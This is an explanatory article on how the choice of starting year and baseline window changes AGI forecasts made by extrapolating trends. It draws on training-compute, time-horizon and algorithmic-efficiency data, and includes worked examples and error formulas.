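# How the choice of starting year changes AGI forecasts made from trend lines

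## From a trend line to a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers several ways to forecast when AGI will arrive, including expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and the extrapolation of measured trends. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a line to past growth in some quantity, such as the computing power that goes into AI systems or their test scores, and extends the line until it reaches a level that stands for AGI. Models of computing power usually include this step too.

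Forecasters have to choose the year in which a trend line starts. AI research dates from the 1950s, and growth since then has been uneven. For example, the computing power used for leading systems rose much faster after about 2010 than before. A line that includes the slower years is less steep than one that starts in the faster years, so it reaches any given future level later. Two forecasters who choose different starting years can therefore give dates decades apart, even if they agree on AI's current level and on what would count as AGI.

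### Measure, window, curve and target

A forecaster makes four choices when extrapolating a trend. The first is a measure, a quantity with a record over time. The second is the baseline window, the span of past data used for the fit, whose first year is the starting year. The third is a curve, usually a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The fourth is a target, the level of the measure that counts as AGI. The forecast date is when the fitted curve reaches the target.

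*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) documents these choices for a chart of AI progress. The measure is the length of task that AI models complete with 80% probability, and the window runs from 14 February 2019 to 19 November 2025. The data include 32 models, but the fit uses only the ten with "gpt" in their names. The curve is an ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of the task lengths. The chart extends this line to the end of 2030 to project the task length at that date. A forecast of AGI uses the same line but starts with a task length and finds the year when the line reaches it.

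Three kinds of measure are most common in the field. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only the final training run, because researchers seldom report the compute used in earlier experiments. Training compute is an input, and it leaves out better algorithms, which get more from the same hardware. Effective compute includes these improvements by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

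Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure what a model can do, but their scores cannot exceed 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Sarma and colleagues report that scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, and a score of 86% cannot double. Forecasters avoid this limit by combining many benchmarks into one index with no upper limit, or by using time horizons.

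A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI can run unattended.

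None of these scales has a point that marks AGI. The time horizon scale cannot have one because, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure, a system able to do every task an expert can, however long, has an infinite horizon. Forecasters therefore forecast narrower milestones instead. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month of working time (167 hours) on software tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human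 researchers with no AI.

The choice of target can affect the forecast date more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The choice of measure seems to matter less, at least when all the data are recent. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and their simple trend models gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

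Most forecasters assume exponential growth, in which a quantity takes the same time to double at every stage. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. An S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, is hard to use before growth has begun to slow, because tiny differences in the data then produce very different ceilings. If AGI does arrive and the time horizon becomes infinite on some date, however, the horizon has to grow superexponentially, with a doubling time that gets shorter.

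### The date formula

Let D be the doubling time and N the number of doublings between the current value and the target. Then

N = log2(target / current value)

date = now + D × N

In a real example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. One month of work, 167 hours, is about 257 times as long, or eight doublings. With a doubling time of 218 days, the trend line reaches one month 4.8 years after o1's release.

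The baseline window enters through D. Suppose that one window gives a doubling time D1 and another gives D2, and that both forecasters start from the same current value. Their dates are now + D1 × N and now + D2 × N, so the gap between them is

N × (D1 − D2)

The gap between two forecast dates grows in proportion to the number of doublings needed to reach the target. If one starting year gives a doubling time of twelve months and another gives six, the forecast dates are one year apart for a target two doublings away and ten years apart for a target twenty doublings away. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days on its data with a start in 2019 and 89 days with a start in 2024, so the two dates for a target eight doublings away are 2.3 years apart.

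A mistake about the current value, by contrast, shifts the date by the same amount whether the target is near or far. If the true value is lower than the forecaster thinks by a factor of k, the date moves later by D × log2(k). In Kwa and colleagues' forecast, a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years, while a time horizon half as long would add only 0.6. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on the same data, accordingly advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current point.

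That advice holds for modest errors, but the errors may be large. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the ones in the companies' data. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which delays the forecast date by nearly three years at a doubling time of seven months. If the factor is constant, the delay is the same for every target. Naam finds that the factor is growing, in which case horizons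 on real work grow more slowly than the trend line and the delay increases with the distance to the target.

Short-range forecasts use the formula in reverse, to find the level at a given date. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what it would be at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra predicted 24 hours, to allow for the chance that the trend had sped up. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100. The measurement was poor evidence by itself, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also had examples of AI agents finishing well-specified projects that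 would take people weeks.

The episode shows a limit of the rule about near targets. Starting from five hours, a trend that doubles every six months reaches 20 hours in a year, and one that doubles every three months reaches it in six months. The dates are only six months apart, but at the end of the year the slower trend is at 20 hours and the faster one is at 80. A choice of window that hardly moves the date can therefore still lead to a badly wrong forecast of what AI will be able to do next December.

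### A worked example with two speeds

An invented series can isolate the effect of the starting year. The series has one value a year from 2000 to 2020, with no noise. It grows by 0.5 doublings a year until 2010 and by 2 doublings a year afterwards. Measured in doublings from the first value, it is at 0 in 2000, 5 in 2010 and 25 in 2020. The target is 45, which is 20 doublings above the 2020 value.

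| Data that set the slope | Doublings a year | Where the extrapolation starts | Date of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2 | last point (the fitted line passes through it) | 2030 |
| 2000–2020 | 1.25 | last point | 2036 |
| 2000–2020 | 1.25 | fitted line | late 2038 |
| 2000–2010 | 0.5 | last point | 2060 |

The year 2010 is a breakpoint, a date when the trend changes its slope, its level or both. Because 2010 falls in the middle of the data, the line fitted to all twenty-one values has a slope halfway between the slopes before and after it. Extended from the last point, that line takes 16 years to cover 20 doublings, while the recent trend takes 10, so the error in slope delays the forecast by six years.

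However, the fitted line passes below the last point, because a straight line through data that bend upwards is too high in the middle and too low at the ends. In 2020 the line is at 21.4 doublings, but the true value is 25. At 1.25 doublings a year, the line takes 2.9 years to cover the 3.6 doublings that have already happened. This error in level accounts for the difference between 2036 and late 2038.

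Which of the two errors is larger depends on the target. If the target were only two doublings above the 2020 value, the recent trend would reach it in one year, and the average slope, drawn from the last point, would reach it in 1.6 years. The fitted line would still reach it 2.9 years later than that, in the middle of 2024. So the claim that the window matters little for near targets holds only for forecasters who start from the current value. For a near target, a date read from a line fitted to a long, bending record can be wrong by more than the time left until the target is reached.

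Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a general reason for starting a forecast from the last data point. Forecasting from an ordinary fitted line assumes that departures from the trend are temporary, so the next value should return towards the line. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift, in which departures are permanent and accumulate, so the best forecast starts from the latest value. They tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what followed. On average, its forecasts were more accurate than those from the fitted line, especially at short range. The case for starting from the last point is weaker for AI capabilities, where that point may be a single model with an uncertain score. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the time horizon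 of any one model.

The 2060 date, which ignores the latest decade, is the right forecast for someone who believes that the fast decade was a one-off and the old rate will now return. On that view, the fast decade was a level shift, meaning a single jump (here spread over ten years) after which the old rate may continue. A slope change, by contrast, is a lasting change in the rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues face the same question about the faster growth since 2024. They think it may come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions. They allow that the gain could be a one-time boost from easy improvements, but on balance they expect such training to speed up the trend.

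### Long windows and short ones

When the data are clean and the breakpoint is known, the recent window is the better one. But real records are noisy, and the breakpoint is usually unknown. A long window has more data but may mix regimes (periods in which growth had different causes and so different rates). A short window is more relevant to current growth, but it has fewer data points, so the estimated trend is less certain.

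Farmer and Lafond put a number on the uncertainty. Take a window with m yearly changes and a forecast τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of one year's change, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the slope from limited data, and the factor in front comes from estimating the size of the noise as well. For a forecast twenty years ahead, a window of twenty yearly changes gives a typical error of 6.7 times the usual yearly fluctuation. Ten changes give 8.8, and five give 14. The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, so it shows how much error a short window adds but leaves out the benefits of using one.

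In early work at METR, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that time horizons doubled about every six months. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They judged that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, so they wrote a new set of very short tasks that let them measure models back to 2019.

Forecasters can sometimes do better by keeping some data from before a breakpoint than by discarding it all, even when they know that a break has occurred. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows this for regressions that forecast one period ahead. The older data bias the estimate but also make it less variable, and the second effect can be larger. The case for keeping more of the older data is stronger when the break is small, when the series has become noisier since the break,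 and when few observations have accumulated after it.

The two-speed example can show how this works for a slope if yearly growth also fluctuates randomly, with a standard deviation of K doublings, and the forecaster estimates the slope as the average yearly change. In 2020 the recent window has ten changes, so the squared error of its slope is K²/10 on average. The full window has twenty, which reduces the squared error from noise to K²/20, but its slope is too low by 0.75, which adds 0.75² to the squared error. Including the slow decade reduces the average squared error only if K is above 3.4 doublings a year, which is more than the growth itself. A forecaster in 2012 has just two fast years of data, so including the slow decade helps once K passes 1.9. If the slow decade had run at 1.5 doublings a year instead of 0.5, including it would help once K passed 0.65.

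Forecasters who use only the data since 2024 are in something like the 2012 position. The change of speed that interests them is recent, so they have few observations of it. Whether they should discard the older data depends on how large the change is compared with the noise, and they have to estimate both from those few observations. Pesaran and Timmermann note that estimates of the date and size of a break are often poor. One of their proposals is to make the forecast from many starting points and average the results, which avoids having to choose one.

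### The candidate starting years

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) observe in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that people usually describe the history of AI as a long preamble followed by a revolution that began in about 2012. They doubt that benchmark curves can show whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or larger budgets. Four starting points recur in the debate over trend lines.

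- The 1950s: John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, as Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts, and Epoch AI's record of training compute begins in 1952.
- 2010–2012: researchers turned to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The usual marker is AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, though Epoch AI finds that 2010 fits the compute data best.
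- About 2020: OpenAI built the large language model GPT-3, and researchers there published scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably with more compute and data.
- 2023–2025: GPT-4 came out in 2023, and from 2024 developers released reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

The earliest start, in the 1950s, produces a trend line that joins programs with little in common, which makes it doubtful that the line tracks a single technology. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The latest start leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had six models for their 2024–2025 trend, whereas Epoch AI's compute data covered more than 120 systems in 2022.

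## Training compute: trends from 1952, 2010 and 2015

Training compute has a longer record than the other commonly used measures, so forecasters have more starting years to choose from. Published estimates of its doubling time range from about three months to about two years, largely because they cover different periods and different groups of systems.

### From two eras to three

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in 2018 and which most people know as "AI and Compute". They took 15 well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Where they knew enough about a network, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the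 chips ran at about a third of that speed. For AlexNet the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.)

Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size hardly affect the slope, because compute grew by a factor of 300,000, about 18 doublings, between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in 2017. That is one doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. The post originally gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts quotes.

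OpenAI later added older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Up to 2012, training compute in these results doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. The older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend.

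In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 123 systems. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet at least one criterion for notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a notable setting. Epoch AI chose systems from 2020 onwards by judgement because they had had little time to collect citations. It also removed five systems that had used unusually little compute for their date, then fitted separate lines to three groups.

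| Systems | Window | Number of systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 |

Epoch AI rounds these doubling times to about 20, 6 and 10 months. The 58 years before 2010 include only three more systems than the six years of large-scale models, so the longer window has almost none of its usual advantage of more data.

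### Starting in 2010 or 2012

Epoch AI prefers to date the start of deep learning to 2010 rather than 2012, the year AlexNet won its competition, because most of AlexNet's distinctive features already existed by 2010. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips (GPUs) since at least 2006, and by 2010 some networks had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Speech recognition researchers were also turning to deep learning before AlexNet's win.

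Starting the trend in 2010 or 2012 makes almost no difference to its slope. The doubling time is 5.6 months for systems from 2010 onwards and 5.7 months for those from 2012 onwards. Only seven of the 98 systems date from the disputed years, 2010 and 2011, and there is no jump in the data at either starting date. For a target 20 doublings away, the two starting years give forecast dates two months apart. The doubling time for the earlier era changes slightly more, from 21.3 months if the era ends in 2009 to 19.6 months if it ends in 2011.

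### Why the 2018 estimate was too fast

Epoch AI's doubling time of nearly six months is much longer than OpenAI's 3.4 months, although both trends start at about the same point. When Epoch AI limited its own data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero published in December 2017, 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so sample size does not explain the gap. Extending that window to February 2022 raised the doubling time to 5.7 months. Both windows started in the same year, so the difference came from the year they ended.

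A simple slowdown after 2017 does not fit the numbers well. From December 2017 to February 2022 the doubling time was 4.5 months, so the trend over the whole window is slower than the trend in either part. This is possible because the two partial trend lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one begins at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower.

Epoch AI favours the explanation that the earlier line mixes two groups of systems. Seven of the 31 systems were far larger than their contemporaries, and all seven appeared after September 2015. Because this jump in size came near the end of a short window, it made the line steeper and looked like faster growth. Without those seven systems, the doubling time up to December 2017 was 4.5 months, with a wide interval of 3.2 to 7.8 months. Epoch AI also points to cost, which outside estimates put at $35 million for AlphaGo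 Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

A 2024 Epoch AI analysis treats AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data, which is unusual for modern AI. Including them makes growth among the largest systems look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards.

The training compute of these outliers is uncertain. Epoch AI's 2022 paper cites an estimate that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A newer Epoch AI table, with data to September 2025, lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, roughly 300 times less. With the newer figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. The new table still shows faster growth from AlexNet to GNMT, a 2016 Google translation system that is the largest system in the table before 2018, with compute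 doubling every 3.5 months.

### The large models from late 2015

The third era begins with the first AlphaGo. According to Epoch AI, a few companies then began training models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of other systems, and the compute used for these models grew more slowly from there. This would be both a level shift and a slope change in the trend.

Epoch AI calls the division into three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions. The researchers first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that would select the same models. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years. Lower thresholds, which admit up to 32 models instead of 20, lengthen the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slope is therefore fairly robust to the choice of threshold, but this does not show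 that the large models form a separate group.

The slower slope is also uncertain. For 2016 to 2022 alone, the interval for the doubling time runs from 7.9 to 25.6 months. Among systems that set a record for compute, the doubling time after 2015 is about a year if the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but close to the 2010 to 2015 figure if they are left out.

The two trends could not both have continued for long. The large-scale line was about 1,300 times above the regular-scale line in 2016, but only 30 times above it by early 2022. At those rates they would meet in about 2027, after which the "large" models would use less training compute than ordinary ones. So a forecaster who extends the ten-month doubling time into the 2030s is assuming either that compute growth for ordinary models will also slow or that the largest models will not be on the large-scale line.

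Epoch AI suggests several causes for the slower growth, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of training across very large clusters, budget limits, and undisclosed large models. A chip shortage would have slowed growth only temporarily, while budget limits could slow it for much longer. If some large models were undisclosed, the measured slowdown would be larger than the real one.

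### The 3.4-month trend after 2018

OpenAI said in its post that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and used the trend to argue that AGI was plausible in the near term.

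The trend did not last. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, compared it with GPT-3, which took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, against 20,000 on their trend line for that date. That 5.5-fold shortfall is only about eight months of growth at the trend's rate, and Lohn and Musser describe the trend as holding more or less up to GPT-3. But their line passes well below AlphaGo Zero. A forecaster who started from AlphaGo Zero's compute, as estimated at the time, and applied the same doubling time would have expected a model with about 400 times GPT-3's training compute.

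Lohn and Musser also calculated that staying on the trend would have required, by the end of 2021, a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. The cost of a run would pass the annual cost of the Apollo programme in October 2024 and US GDP in June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it had not done so already.

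The trend line projected that the largest training run would reach a million petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2021. The largest run before 2022 in Epoch AI's table used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, still used less than the line had projected for 2021. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line was nearly a thousand times too high.

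### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 in its earlier paper. It also dropped its old definition of a large-scale model and tracked the systems that were among the ten largest at release. The table converts Epoch AI's yearly growth rates into doubling times and adds two later estimates.

| Systems | Window | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
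|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 |
| Notable models | 2010 – September 2025 | 4.7× | 5.4 |
| Ten largest | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 |
| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo outliers | 2018 – May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 |
| Ten largest language models | June 2017 – May 2024 | 10× | 3.6 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 |
| Frontier language models | 2020 – November 2026 | 5× | 5.2 |

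The estimate to September 2025 uses 428 models and has a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 times growth a year, though Epoch AI's headline figure for the same data is 4.4. The newest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth as 4 to 5 times a year, and later estimates are consistent with that.

The exception is the trend for language models, which starts in 2017, the year of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Language models were then much smaller than the largest game-playing and image systems. The tenfold yearly growth is an average over the whole window. Growth was faster than that until language models caught up around 2020, when GPT-3 came out, and then slowed to about five times a year, the same rate as the field overall. A trend line from 2017 therefore includes a one-time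 catch-up. For a target 20 doublings away, it gives a date more than two and a half years earlier than a line from 2020 does.

Growth in training compute among the ten largest systems of any kind also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly in the early 2010s because experiments were small compared with the hardware that already existed, but that past about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI's formal tests support a break in the trend for this group but not for notable models as a whole.

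Epoch AI also checked its rates against known models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four times a year leads to 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and five times a year leads to 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25. This test is slightly too easy, because the data behind the rates include GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the ten largest. A forecaster who used those rates in 2020 would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a wide range that includes Epoch AI's estimate. The 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 3 × 10^26, fourteen times the estimate.

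### From GPT-3 to 10^30 FLOP

This example uses an illustrative target of 10^30 FLOP, since nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. The target is 21.6 doublings above GPT-3 (May 2020), which used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and 11 doublings above Grok 4 (July 2025).

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | 10^30 FLOP, counting from GPT-3 | 10^30 FLOP, counting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | All systems, 1952–2010 | 2056 | 2043 |
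| 10 months | Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2038 | 2034 |
| 6 months | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's selected results, 2012–2017 | 2026 | 2028 |

When extended from GPT-3, the trends reach the target 30 years apart, although they use the same measure and starting value. The trend with a 3.4-month doubling time reaches the target of 10^30 FLOP in July 2026. At that time, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which used 1/2,000 of that compute.

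Compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, doubling every 5.8 months, which provides a test of the other rates. Doubling every 20 months would have produced eightfold growth, and doubling every ten months about 70-fold. The date based on six-month doubling therefore stays at 2031 when the count restarts from Grok 4, while the date based on 20-month doubling moves 13 years earlier. The gap between the earliest and latest dates also shrinks, from 30 years to 15, because fewer doublings remain.

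Epoch AI's trend line begins at about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952, and GPT-3, 68 years later, is 63 doublings above that. A forecaster who uses all the data from 1952 to GPT-3 therefore gets an average doubling time of 13 months, which puts 10^30 FLOP in late 2043. To get the 2056 date, the forecaster has to end the window in 2010 and assume that growth will return to the pace of Moore's law.

Growth will probably slow towards that pace at some point, because most of the growth since 2010 has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's current figures, the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while AI chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would take 4.7 years to go from Grok 4's level to 10^30 FLOP, and a training run would then cost about 370 times as much as Grok 4's.

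Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has also grown, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. Companies could make up for shorter runs by using more chips. Another Epoch AI analysis expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors will want to see returns before funding the next one. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates from hardware that the raw speed of frontier training systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026, excluding changes in run length.

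### Compute as a measure of capability

A compute trend measures how much computation developers use for training, which is only loosely linked to what the models can do. OpenAI's post listed several important results that needed very little compute. The Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train in 2017. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero took about 18,000 times as much in the same year, yet the Transformer had far more influence on later AI.

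Fast growth in compute is also ambiguous evidence about when AGI will arrive. Garfinkel points out that the data behind "AI and Compute" can easily support the opposite of the usual conclusion. If AI made a given amount of progress between 2012 and 2018, then the more compute grew over those years, the less each doubling contributed. A forecaster who learns that compute grew faster than expected should therefore expect more compute in the future but less progress from each doubling. The forecast date of AGI could move earlier or later, and it would move later if the fast growth was too expensive to continue.

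The record is also becoming less complete, because Epoch AI leaves out models for which it has no compute estimate, and compute is harder to estimate when companies keep their training details secret. If the missing models are mostly large ones, the fitted line is too shallow and too low in recent years.

Growth in compute and growth in capability can also change speed at different times. Epoch AI describes the training compute of frontier language models since 2020 with a single growth rate, but METR's time horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability,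 so a forecast that fixes its target at 10^30 FLOP can predict AGI too late even if it predicts the growth of compute exactly.

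## Algorithmic progress and the year it is measured from

To extrapolate effective compute, a forecaster also needs to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. A method that gets the same test result with half the compute is twice as efficient. Efficiency gains come from better network designs, training methods and data.

The starting year of an efficiency estimate determines both the period over which the rate is averaged and the baseline, the older method against which researchers compare newer ones. The baseline would be a recurrent network for 2012 and a Transformer for 2020. This choice affects the estimated rate if improvements save a larger share of compute in larger models, and experiments suggest that the most important ones do.

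### Three estimates of the rate

Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented later open-source networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at classifying images. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this requirement fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, which means it halved about every 16 months. AlexNet took only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so this rate describes small models.

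For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) used no fixed target. They collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to them. In its simplest form, the law gives a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. To include algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication year. For example, effective N is N × e^(g(Y − Y0)), where Y is the publication year, Y0 is the reference year and g is a rate estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth in efficiency. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

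Changing the reference year Y0 does not affect this result, because it multiplies every effective value by the same constant. This holds only because the formula assumes the same proportional gain for models of every size. Versions in which α and β changed over time fitted the data about as well, so the data do not show whether this assumption is correct.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the speed of progress had changed, by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and they had little data from before that year. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, although their test could have missed a smaller one.

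The third estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who measured performance with a capability score based on 38 benchmarks. They modelled the score C of a model trained with F operations as

C = k × ln F + b

Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives k, which measures how much the score rises with extra compute. The rest of the score, b, measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, halving every 4.6 months. This estimate is very sensitive to k, with a factor of 4 from LLaMA 2 models alone, 20 from LLaMA 3.1 models alone, and a full range of 1 to 50.

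The three studies measured different things, so their halving times of 16, 8 and under 5 months don't by themselves show that progress accelerated. Method alone can make a large difference. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law to image-recognition results and found that compute requirements halved every nine months, not 16. Of the two language-model studies, the 2024 one covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The other uses benchmark scores, which also reflect later training, including the training that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is more than two years of progress at the 2024 study's rate.

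### Estimates for earlier periods

Most estimates that go back further than 2012 concern other kinds of software. Ho and colleagues (2024) describe two studies of linear programming, a standard method for planning and allocation problems. Between 1988 and 1995, new versions made one leading program more than 1,000 times faster, doubling its speed about every eight months. From about 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made such programs only nine times faster, doubling their speed every six years.

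A trend fitted to the first period would have badly overestimated progress in the second. However, the studies are not fully comparable, and a speed-up ratio leaves out problems that earlier programs could not solve. For a different class of problems, logical satisfiability, 2019 programs running on 1999 computers solved about as many cases as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. Two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

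The review's only comparison for neural networks that goes back to the 1980s is Karpathy (2022), which rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% by applying modern training methods without making it larger. This result does not give a halving time because it measures the gain in accuracy rather than the saving in compute. A forecaster who wants an effective-compute trend from the 1950s would have to take a rate from other software or assume one.

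### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the measured gains to particular inventions. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from LSTMs (the recurrent networks common before 2017) to Transformers, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total was under 100, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from their rate.

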